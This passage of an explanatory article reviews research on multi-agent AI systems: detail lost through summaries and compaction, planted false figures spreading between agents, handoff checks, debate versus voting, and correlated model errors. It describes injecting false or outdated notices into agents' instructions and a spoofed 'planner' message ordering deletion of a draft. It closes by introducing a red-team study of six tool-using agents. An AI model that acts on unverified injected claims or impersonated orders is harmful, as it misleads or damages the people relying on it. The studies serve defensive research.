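or about 72%. The observed score was 80.9%. Other models did better than constant loss predicts as well, by very different amounts:

| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Observed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
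| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |

Repeated tasks are part of the explanation. Most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues repeated a single edit ten times, and GPT 5.4 kept 87.1%, versus 66.9% when the edits varied. Gemini's scores fit this explanation. It scored 83.9% after six round trips, close to the 82.3% that constant loss predicts, then lost only 3 more points over the last four.

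Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. Every document had at least five different edits, so no edit could recur in the first five round trips. After those five, GPT 5.4 was already at 79.4%, compared with the 74.6% expected from constant loss.

Differences between documents probably account for much of the rest. If a fifth of the documents lost 16% in every round trip and the others lost nothing, the average after one round trip would be 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten it would be 83.5%, because the fragile documents would have little left to lose and the others would be intact. The real results partly fit this pattern. Most of the damage came from rare failures in which a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs had had at least one such failure.

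The smooth average is therefore a poor guide to any one document, which may survive several edits intact and then lose much of its content in the next. The loss also continued when the researchers extended the test. GPT 5.4's score fell from about 73% after 20 sessions to 59% after 100, with no sign of levelling off. In the relayed news story the count did level off, perhaps because the next agent has little reason to cut a 50-word text that contains only the main points.

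### Agents that summarise their own history

An agent working alone can also form a relay chain. Its context fills with instructions, tool results and its own reasoning. Before the context is full, the software has the model summarise this history, then replaces the history with the summary so that the agent can continue. This is called context compaction. On a long task it may happen several times, and each new summary then includes a summary of the previous one. Although the agent wrote the summary itself, after compaction it knows no more about the earlier work than a colleague given the same text.

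Suppose the planner tells an agent at the start that the 8% must never appear without mentioning the eleven routes. Two hours later, the agent compacts its history and records that delays fell by 8% and that the draft is half finished, but omits the restriction, which is the kind of information that disappeared first in the news story. It will then write the second half of the draft without following the restriction, because nothing in its context indicates that there was one.

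Neither Ghafouri and Ferrara nor Laban and colleagues tested compaction, and there are reasons to expect smaller losses from it. The agent has a task to guide its summary, whereas the agents in the relay only had to pass the story on. A long job may need five compactions rather than a hundred. The agent can also often reopen the original files, although it has to recognise when it needs to.

Leaving out unneeded material can help. In DELEGATE-52, removing the unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. The model also preserved 91% of 1,000-token documents but only 60% of 10,000-token documents. An agent that carries its full history may therefore make more mistakes than one with a good summary.

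Exempting some text from summarising is a sensible precaution. Software can copy the user's instructions word for word into each new context and keep the full history in a file, with references in the summary so that the agent can find the relevant part. Qualifications and sources survive better in a record attached to each claim than in a sentence that the model rewrites every time. If the agent keeps notes in a file, the software should let it add new lines without writing out the old ones again, because the models in DELEGATE-52 made most of their changes by rewriting whole documents.

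## How a false claim passes down a chain and where a check stops it

The relay experiments started from correct texts and measured what the models lost or altered. If the first message is already wrong, later agents can add further errors even when they pass it on exactly, because they calculate with it and draw conclusions from it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked wrong figures through a team of agents that analysed company accounts. The team had the same four roles as the one in the bus example: researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer.

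### From a wrong cost to an approved conclusion

Suppose the researcher writes that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, but the company's filing gives $63.1 billion. The analyst sees only the researcher's text, compares the figure with the previous year's, and reports an increase of 8.3%. The writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer cannot open the filing either, so it checks only that the report is internally consistent and approves it.

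An increase of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, Boeing's costs fell by 4%, and the writer has explained an increase that never happened.

Each step makes the error harder to detect. To check the researcher's figure, someone only has to find one number in the filing. The analyst's 8.3% may not appear in any filing, so a checker has to work out which two figures the analyst used, look up both and repeat the calculation. Checking only the arithmetic won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct. The writer's explanation is even harder to check, because supply chains may well have been disrupted that year, and a checker could confirm the disruption and still miss the error. The reviewer's approval adds no evidence, but a reader may assume that somebody compared the report with the filing.

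In Singh and Pawar's version of this example, the writer's sentence still includes the $71.2 billion figure, so a reader with the filing could catch the error even at the end of the chain. If the writer had mentioned only rising costs, the reader would have no number to check against the filing.

### Detecting 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar tested four agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, on 140 questions about real company filings from FinanceBench, a test set with known answers. After the researcher agent extracted the figures for a question, a program altered two or three of them, introducing 346 errors in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other three agents then continued as usual.

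Two checkers examined each agent's text. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for suspicious claims without access to any source. A simple program compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's unaltered text.

| Output of | Found by model judge | Found by number matcher | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
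| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The number of errors each checker found fell most at the first handoff, where figures became calculations. The reviewer hardly changed anything. Both checkers missed the same 82 errors (23.7%) in the final report. But at least one checker found 70.5% of the errors at every stage, so most errors remained testable.

The percentages are shares of all 346 errors at every stage, so part of the decline probably comes from figures that the agents left out. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, the researchers could not find 39% of the planted figures in the final reports. A checker cannot detect a figure that has been left out, but a growth rate calculated from it may remain in the report.

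A stronger judge detects more errors, but without the filing it can only assess whether a number is plausible. On the researcher's output, where the errors are easiest to see, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. A percentage that is 30 points too high often looks absurd, but a cost that is 13% too high is believable for a company like Boeing. Singh and Pawar also don't report how often the judges flagged correct figures, and a judge told to look for suspicious claims could score well by flagging too much.

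### An end check and checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then ran the whole team with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. The first had no checks, the second had a check after the reviewer, and the third checked the message at each of the three handoffs before the next agent used it. All the checks used the same program, which compared figures with reference values and allowed a difference of 2%. When a handoff check found an error, it added a correction to the message and told the next agent to use it.

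| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check ran after the last agent had finished and only recorded errors without correcting them. The survival rate of errors with the end check should therefore equal the rate without checks, apart from chance, and the difference of 2.3 points comes to eight errors. A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back with the right figures. In the first experiment, the number matcher found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so such a check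 might remove many of them. An early check would still save work, because a late correction means redoing the growth rate and the explanation as well.

The checks were also given the correct figures to compare against. A developer who already had those figures would not need an agent to extract them. In a real system, the check would have to find the figure in the filing, with the right year and unit, and it would sometimes fail. Finding the figure is easiest at the first handoff, where the message still has the same form as the source and the software that gave the researcher the filing can also give it to the check. That is a good reason to check early, although the measured 42-point advantage would probably be smaller without the correct figures.

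The study's design also favours the first check because the researchers planted every error before the first handoff. If the analyst divides the wrong numbers after that check, only a later one can catch the error. Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, and they expect the checks to do worse on them.

Only one of the handoff checks' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. In 87 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score, and point out that the score, which a model assigned, could not reflect whether the figures were true. The score is also noisy, because reports with an end check scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check, although the end check changed nothing in them. The handoff checks lowered the score by 0.23 compared with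 no check, which is a smaller difference, so their effect on quality is unclear.

### Why the escape probabilities do not multiply

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next change depends only on the current state. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. From the detection rates of the three handoff checks, they derive the probability of escaping each one and multiply:

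0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The measured survival rate was 0.162. The paper attributes the gap to figures that the checks missed because agents had rounded, converted or written them differently, such as "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion". This can't be the whole explanation, because the three measured rates already include such misses.

The larger problem is that the checks were not independent. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one applies to the errors that the earlier checks missed. Here, all three are shares of the original 346. The detection rates correspond to 261 errors for the first check, 179 for the second and 37 for the third, but together the checks caught only 266 different errors, so the later two found just five that the first had missed. Their other catches were errors that the first check had already marked but that were still in the text. A program that fails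 to recognise a number at one handoff will probably fail at the next one too.

Eighty errors, or 23.1%, got past every check. Fewer reached the final report, because agents leave out some figures anyway. If the 80 survived at the same rate as errors in the version without checks, about 49 of them would reach the report. The measured 16.2% is 56 errors, so the other seven or so would be errors that a check caught but an agent kept. This rough reconstruction explains the measured figure better than the product does.

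The same counts weaken the claim that nearly 90% of errors cannot be corrected once they are part of a narrative. Only about 85 of the 346 errors were still in the writer's text, because the earlier checks had helped to remove the rest. The third check caught 37 of these, or 43%. By the same measure, the first check caught 78% of the errors that reached it and the second caught 74%. Checks catch a smaller share of errors later in the chain, but the decline is much less steep than the escape probabilities suggest.

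Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritize the first check. It caught the most errors, but catching an error did not always remove it. After the first check, 70.2% of the planted figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without checks, though the analyst may have mentioned some of them only to note the correction. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check. The study did not test the first check alone, so it can't show whether the later checks are needed.

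### How a false claim spreads through a network

In a one-way chain, a claim passes each agent once. Where agents read each other's messages over several rounds, a claim can come back to an agent that has already dropped it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as the spread of an infection. The system is a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output enters another's context. For a single false claim, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on it in round t. The next round follows from

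sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here β is the propagation probability, the chance that a sender that relies on the claim passes it on to a receiver in one round. The decay rate δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it. The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. If two senders rely on the claim and β is 0.5, the probability that the receiver adopts it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

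While only a few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies to a condition for growth:

β × ρ(A) > δ

A is the table of which agents read which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly messages feed back to where they came from. ρ(A) is 3 for four agents that all read one another and about 1.7 for a hub that exchanges messages with three workers. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the claim spreads among the four peers because βρ(A) is 0.6, which is more than δ. It dies out in the hub network, where βρ(A) is about 0.35.

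For a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the condition never predicts growth, but a false claim can still reach the last agent, as the Boeing figure did. The condition is therefore useful only for networks with loops, and the spread of a claim along a chain has to be calculated step by step.

Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The fitted decay rates for different topologies ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never dropped it. But models are trained to follow their instructions, and these agents had little reason to doubt the notice. The test therefore shows how far a claim spreads once an agent has accepted it, rather than how readily agents accept false claims.

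When the researchers inserted false claims into ordinary messages without justification, fewer than 12% reached the final output in almost every setting, although the rate for MetaGPT was 46.7% on multi-step logic and calculation problems. Claims with an official-sounding justification reached the final output most of the time. The propagation probability therefore depends on how a claim is worded and where it enters, but the model treats it as a constant. The researchers also chose β and δ to fit curves they had already observed, and they describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

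How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, a claim that started with the supervising agent reached the whole system, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. If a developer can't check every message, the supervising agent's messages are a sensible place to start.

### Blocking a claim between agents

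To stop false claims from spreading, Xie and colleagues put a layer of software between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through so the work doesn't stall.

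Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The developer can pass these on with a warning, verify only those from influential agents, or verify all of them. The table gives averages across three frameworks and several ways of presenting the false claim.

| Protection | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% |
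| Pass unconfirmed claims on with a warning | 89% | 88% |
| Verify those from influential agents | 93% | 91% |
| Verify all unconfirmed claims | 94% | 93% |

Verifying everything improved on a warning by only five points and used almost three times as many tokens per usable result. Two existing safety tools kept the false claim out of 76% and 79% of final outputs, but only 16% and 11% of their runs produced a usable result. They protected the output mostly by preventing the agents from finishing the work.

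The researchers also removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without the ability to block or return claims, the layer kept only 3.1% of outputs free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection, although it used nearly five times as many tokens. Detecting an error without acting on it made almost no difference, as with Singh and Pawar's end check.

The results also depend on the sources the software can check claims against. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base they had built themselves. A deployed system may have no knowledge base for its subject, and if a false claim entered the confirmed record, the software would reject true claims that contradict it. Protection was also weaker in LangGraph. When the false claim came with an official-sounding justification, between 58% and 86% of outputs there stayed free of it.

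### When later agents correct an error

Later agents sometimes improve what they receive. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or incorrect claims, where lower is better. In the 250 chains with three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

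The researchers then traced individual claims from one agent to the next. In the largest group, 35.2%, the next agent corrected a false claim. Another 19.4% became weaker, 21.3% stayed the same and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted 11.4% of the claims, which lowers the score but doesn't give the reader the correct information. In 3.8% of cases, they "corrected" a claim that had been right.

Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The study's averages for each model match its averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. In a separate test that changed the order, GPT-5.3 wrote last and the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first (lower is better). It did better after reading two earlier answers, but the gain was only a little over half the headline result, and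 its accuracy hardly changed.

These agents had advantages that Boeing's analyst lacks. Each received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were common knowledge. An agent can correct an error only if something in its context or training contradicts the error. A model can recognise a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but that training is unlikely to include one company's costs in a particular year.

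Other agents can provide the contradiction, as Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave some or all of three honest agents a false passage about a question, and compared a discussion with a majority vote among three answers produced separately with the same passages. When two or three agents had read the false passage, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over the vote, though not for every model and task. When only one had read it, discussion was never significantly better, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. In those cases, the misinformed agent persuaded peers who would otherwise have outvoted it.

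The recovery was also incomplete, as groups in which every agent had read the false passage still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. Becker and colleagues selected passages that two model judges confirmed as misleading, so less convincing errors would probably do less damage.

They also tried a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. The researchers attributed this to timing, because the agents had already stated their answers. They did not test the verifier earlier in the discussion, so it may also have been bad at judging the claims. It worked better to warn the agents from the start, in one sentence, that the extra information might be unreliable. This warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had the false passage and decided by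 vote. When the passage was true, the warning caused no significant loss of accuracy.

An unreliable checker can make false claims more common. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) ran six agents through five rounds of discussion. Without planted errors, the rate of false claims stayed level or fell slightly. It grew by 28% when one agent planted false claims, and by 45% when the checker was biased towards accepting them. The paper's tables are inconsistent on several results, including whether errors declined in the runs without planted errors, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, a bad checker could plausibly do more harm than a bad agent, because the other agents have less reason to question a claim that has already passed a check.

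## When agents agree without evidence

A developer who doesn't trust one agent's answer can ask several agents the same question and accept the answer they agree on. If five agents each work out the change in delays from the bus operator's records, their agreement is strong evidence. But if four of them copied the fifth, or all five learned the same mistake in training, their agreement is worth little more than one agent's answer.

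### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure for multiagent debate. Several agents first answer a question separately. Each agent then receives the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and if the agents still disagree, a majority vote can decide.

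In one example, a chest contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered that there were 225 gems, and another gave the correct total of 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. In the next round, it accepted 595.

Du and colleagues tested three copies of GPT-3.5 over two rounds, with 100 problems for each task:

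| Task | One agent | Vote among three | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67% | 69% | 82% |
| School mathematics | 77% | 81% | 85% |

The gain from debate over voting is large for arithmetic but within the margin of error for school mathematics. In some debates, the group reached the right answer even though every agent was wrong at first, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

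The debating agents were "agreeable", and prompts that made them hold on to their own solutions for longer led to better final answers. Debates usually ended in agreement, but sometimes the agents agreed on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it.

### Voting without discussion

A debate differs from a single answer because it involves several agents and because they talk to each other. To separate these two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a model on seven tests and compared nine debate set-ups with a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers.

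| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than voting on some tests. On medical questions, for example, Qwen scored 81% to 82% after debating and 79% with a vote. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored about the same with a vote as with the best debates on the two tests where the researchers tried it.

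Voting works because independent mistakes tend to be outvoted. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time, and one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If the agents always fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single agent.

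Voting also works only when the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose wrongly. Discussion may then work better than voting, as it sometimes did in the misinformation experiments by Becker and colleagues.

### Why debate may not raise average accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of an agent that reads its peers' answers. The agent holds a weight for each possible answer and chooses among the answers, each with a probability proportional to its weight. Each time the agent reads an answer, including its own previous one, it adds one to that answer's weight.

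Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five first answers are right and two are wrong. Adding these to the weights gives 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If all five happen to answer correctly, the chance rises to 11 in 15, or 73%, and if only one does, it falls to 7 in 15, or 47%. Averaged over many debates, these changes cancel out. The chance of being right is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value.

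Debate can even remove the benefit of having several agents. If five agents that are each independently right 80% of the time talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy doesn't change, the group is right 80% of the time. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right 94% of the time.

In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, but Qwen's arithmetic results were worse than convergence alone would explain. A single agent scored 81%, and a vote without debate scored 99%. When all five agents read one another's answers, the final vote scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

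The proof depends on strong assumptions. An agent's peers must on average be as likely to be right as it is, and nobody may bring in new evidence during the debate. Most importantly, each answer counts equally, however good the reasoning behind it. This omits the main reason for holding a debate, that a sound argument should persuade more agents than a bad one. The proof therefore shows only that agents gain nothing on average by counting one another's answers, and it leaves open whether debate can help.

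Choi and colleagues also tested giving right answers an advantage. When software stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. In two more practical versions, agents tended to keep or adopt the majority's answer. This improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was 76.3%, slightly below the vote without debate.

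### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different companies might make their errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

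| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong. But if the pattern is real, a team of the best available models is less diverse than it looks, even if each model comes from a different company.

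Shared errors also make model judges less reliable. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the grades of models less accurate than the judge, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's own.

In a newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. To get that higher score, a developer would have to know in advance which model was best, and including weaker models puts the vote at a disadvantage. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of these answers could be lucky guesses.

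Occasionally, almost all models choose the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did.

### A design that relies on independence

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose a voting system for business tasks such as checking invoices. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. The paper's title refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

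Patel and colleagues describe a system that divides a job into small steps and has five agents, running on different models, carry out each step. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000". If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds agents, up to a total of thirteen. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 0.1% of the time, and a majority of thirteen about once in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million with up to thirteen agents.

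Their own treatment of shared errors casts doubt on that figure. They assume that in a fraction ρ of cases all the agents are right or wrong together, and that otherwise their errors are independent. If p is one agent's error rate and P the error rate of an independent vote, the error rate of the system is at most

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

The reported correlation between different model families is about 0.08. With p at 5%, the formula's second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate of 3.4, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. The paper puts the highest tolerable correlation at about 0.99, but the correlation would have to be below 0.0001 for the formula to guarantee the claimed rate.

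The real correlation is probably above 0.08, because the experiments used only three models and a vote among thirteen has to use each of them several times. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.18 even with more varied sampling. Voting may still cut errors from 5% to perhaps half a percent by this formula, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct a mistake that all the agents share.

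### What went wrong in 3,211 debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do in debates that end with a wrong answer. They ran 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other fields, mostly with teams of three, five or seven agents. From these they selected the 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer. In most tasks, the agents first answered separately, then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence. A debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the answer.

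Language models labelled the errors, and a debate could have several labels. On a sample of 200 debates, the labels matched those of human annotators well. Recovery failures, in which the group missed a chance to correct a mistake or made a correction and then lost it, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, in which the group settled on an answer in a flawed way, appeared in 83.4%. The most common specific errors were sticking to a wrong interpretation after a correction (62.1%) and premature consensus (59.6%), in which agents agree before anyone has independently checked the answer.

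The 94.9% is less informative than it looks, because in almost any debate that lasts several rounds and ends with the wrong answer, the agents must have missed a chance to recover. Pitre and colleagues therefore also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
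| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus only | 20% | 71% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |

They conclude that successful groups make mistakes too but recover from them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the labelling model was told to explain a failure when it read the failed debates but did not know the outcome when it read the successful ones. In another part of the study, a model labelled 304 debates without knowing any of the outcomes. The debates were paired by question, with one in each pair ending correctly and the other incorrectly, and premature consensus was about as common in both groups. Much of the gap in the table may therefore come from the labelling, or from failed debates having harder questions.

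Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first responded to one another's answers. First-round errors were more often misread questions and faulty reasoning. Consensus errors became more common in the second round, and failures to recover became more common in later rounds. This pattern is partly inevitable, since agents can't follow answers they haven't seen, but it makes the second round a sensible time to check evidence, before the group settles. After premature consensus, agents were 2.8 times as likely to start ignoring a tool's result as agents at the same stage of other debates.

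Agreement before any discussion was a better sign that the answer was correct. When all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates, though easier questions probably explain part of this difference. The agents' stated confidence was of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. It rose more in debates that ended wrongly, finishing at 89%, than in debates that ended correctly, where it finished at 93%.

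### When the minority is right

In HiddenBench, groups failed because agents never mentioned the decisive facts, but in many of these debates, an agent had already stated the right answer and the group rejected it. Across the six non-programming task types, a correct minority lost in 13.5% of debates and won in 5.8%. Correct minorities did much worse in larger teams, with about three losses for every two wins in teams of three agents and seven losses for every win in teams of seven.

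Despite this, the final answer was right in 55.8% of debates, compared with 38.7% for the initial majority. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who found that a vote on the first answers was at least as good as a debate. Medical questions distort the average. Only 7% of the initial majorities on them were right, which is worse than guessing, and agents often gave no answer at first. But accuracy also rose by 11 to 20 points on four of the other five kinds of task, and fell by 9 points on the fifth, ethics, where the initial majority was usually right.

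Different set-ups could explain the disagreement. Choi and colleagues mostly used copies of one model with no access to outside information. Many of the teams here combined strong and weak models, and some could search for evidence or use a calculator between rounds. In roughly half of the corrected debates outside medicine, no agent had given the right answer at first, so the correction had to come from new reasoning or evidence.

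### Evidence helps more than extra agents

HotpotQA and MuSiQue are sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Pitre and colleagues gave some teams only the question and let others retrieve relevant text. On the same questions, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly in runs of up to 100 questions.

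| Questions | Evidence | Three agents | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39% | 37% |
| HotpotQA | Retrieval | 74% | 76% |
| MuSiQue | None | 18% | 15% |
| MuSiQue | Retrieval | 53% | 53% |

If no agent in the group has a piece of information, discussion can't supply it, and adding agents trained on much the same text probably won't either. A retrieved document provides information that the group didn't have. It also gives an agent with the correct answer evidence to show the others.

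Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors. But they more often rejected a minority's correct answer or failed to find an answer after an agent had replied that it didn't know, and these failures offset the gain. Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but didn't reduce failures overall.

The debating agents were open models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The strongest current models may know more facts and so gain less from retrieval. They may also be better at recognising a sound argument, which would make debate more useful. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their mistakes would be more alike, and agents that make the same mistake can't correct each other by debating.

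### Warnings before an error

Pitre and colleagues also trained models to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next one. Instead of the text of the messages, these models use 40 measurements, such as how many agents disagree, how many have just changed their answers and how confident they claim to be. The researchers tested the models on the 304 paired debates, keeping both debates about each test question out of the training data.

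| Predicted error | Warnings that were false | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 40% | 31% |
| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 48% | 30% |
| Failure to recover after an agent doesn't know | 12% | 26% |

The models missed more than a quarter of the errors, although the paper's introduction claims very high recall (the share of errors caught). Simple rules can catch more errors, but they also raise more false alarms. Issuing a warning whenever the agents disagree caught 97% of premature consensus cases, but more than half of the warnings were false. For the third error, issuing a warning whenever an agent replies that it doesn't know caught 92% of cases, and 26% of the warnings were false. A developer could add that rule without training a model.

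The labels are uncertain too. When a language model labelled premature consensus twice, using nearly the same definition each time, the two sets of labels agreed on 81% of debates. The proportion of false alarms would also change in a system where these errors were rarer or more common than in the test.

A correct warning doesn't mean the final answer will be wrong, because the three errors were about as common in debates that ended with a correct answer as in those that ended with a wrong one. Pitre and colleagues suggest responding to each warning differently, for example by checking the evidence when agents are about to agree too early. They measured how well the models predict errors, but not whether acting on the warnings improves the answers.

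## Checking who sent a message and what supports it

Suppose the orchestrator in the bus example receives this message: "This is the planner. Delays fell by 8%. I have put the new figures on our website, so delete the old draft." Before deleting anything, the orchestrator needs to separately check whether the planner wrote the message, whether she is allowed to order the deletion, whether the operator's records support the 8% figure, and whether the website shows the new figures.

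| Question | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | A signature or account number, compared with a trusted identity record | The sender may be mistaken, or someone else may control the account |
| May the sender give this instruction? | Permissions that software enforces | The instruction may be unwise |
| What supports the claim? | Comparison with the source | The source may be wrong |
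| Did the stated action happen? | Inspection of the website, file or mailbox concerned | The action may have had other effects |

To sign a message digitally, the sender's software combines the text with a secret key. The receiver's software uses a matching public key to confirm that the signer had the secret key and that the text has not changed since. An identity record links the public key to the planner. None of these steps checks the bus operator's records, so the planner's signature is valid even if she misread the figure. A signature also covers only the exact text. If the next agent rewrites the message, it has to sign the new version itself, and that signature identifies the new author but doesn't confirm that the meaning is unchanged.

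The A2A protocol gives agents a common format for describing themselves, but a self-description doesn't prove an agent's identity. The receiver still has to check it against a record it already trusts.

### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents judge identity and authority largely from the conversation. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to files, messaging services and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and an isolated virtual machine. The agents exchanged messages through email and the chat service Discord, and they could run commands and edit their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

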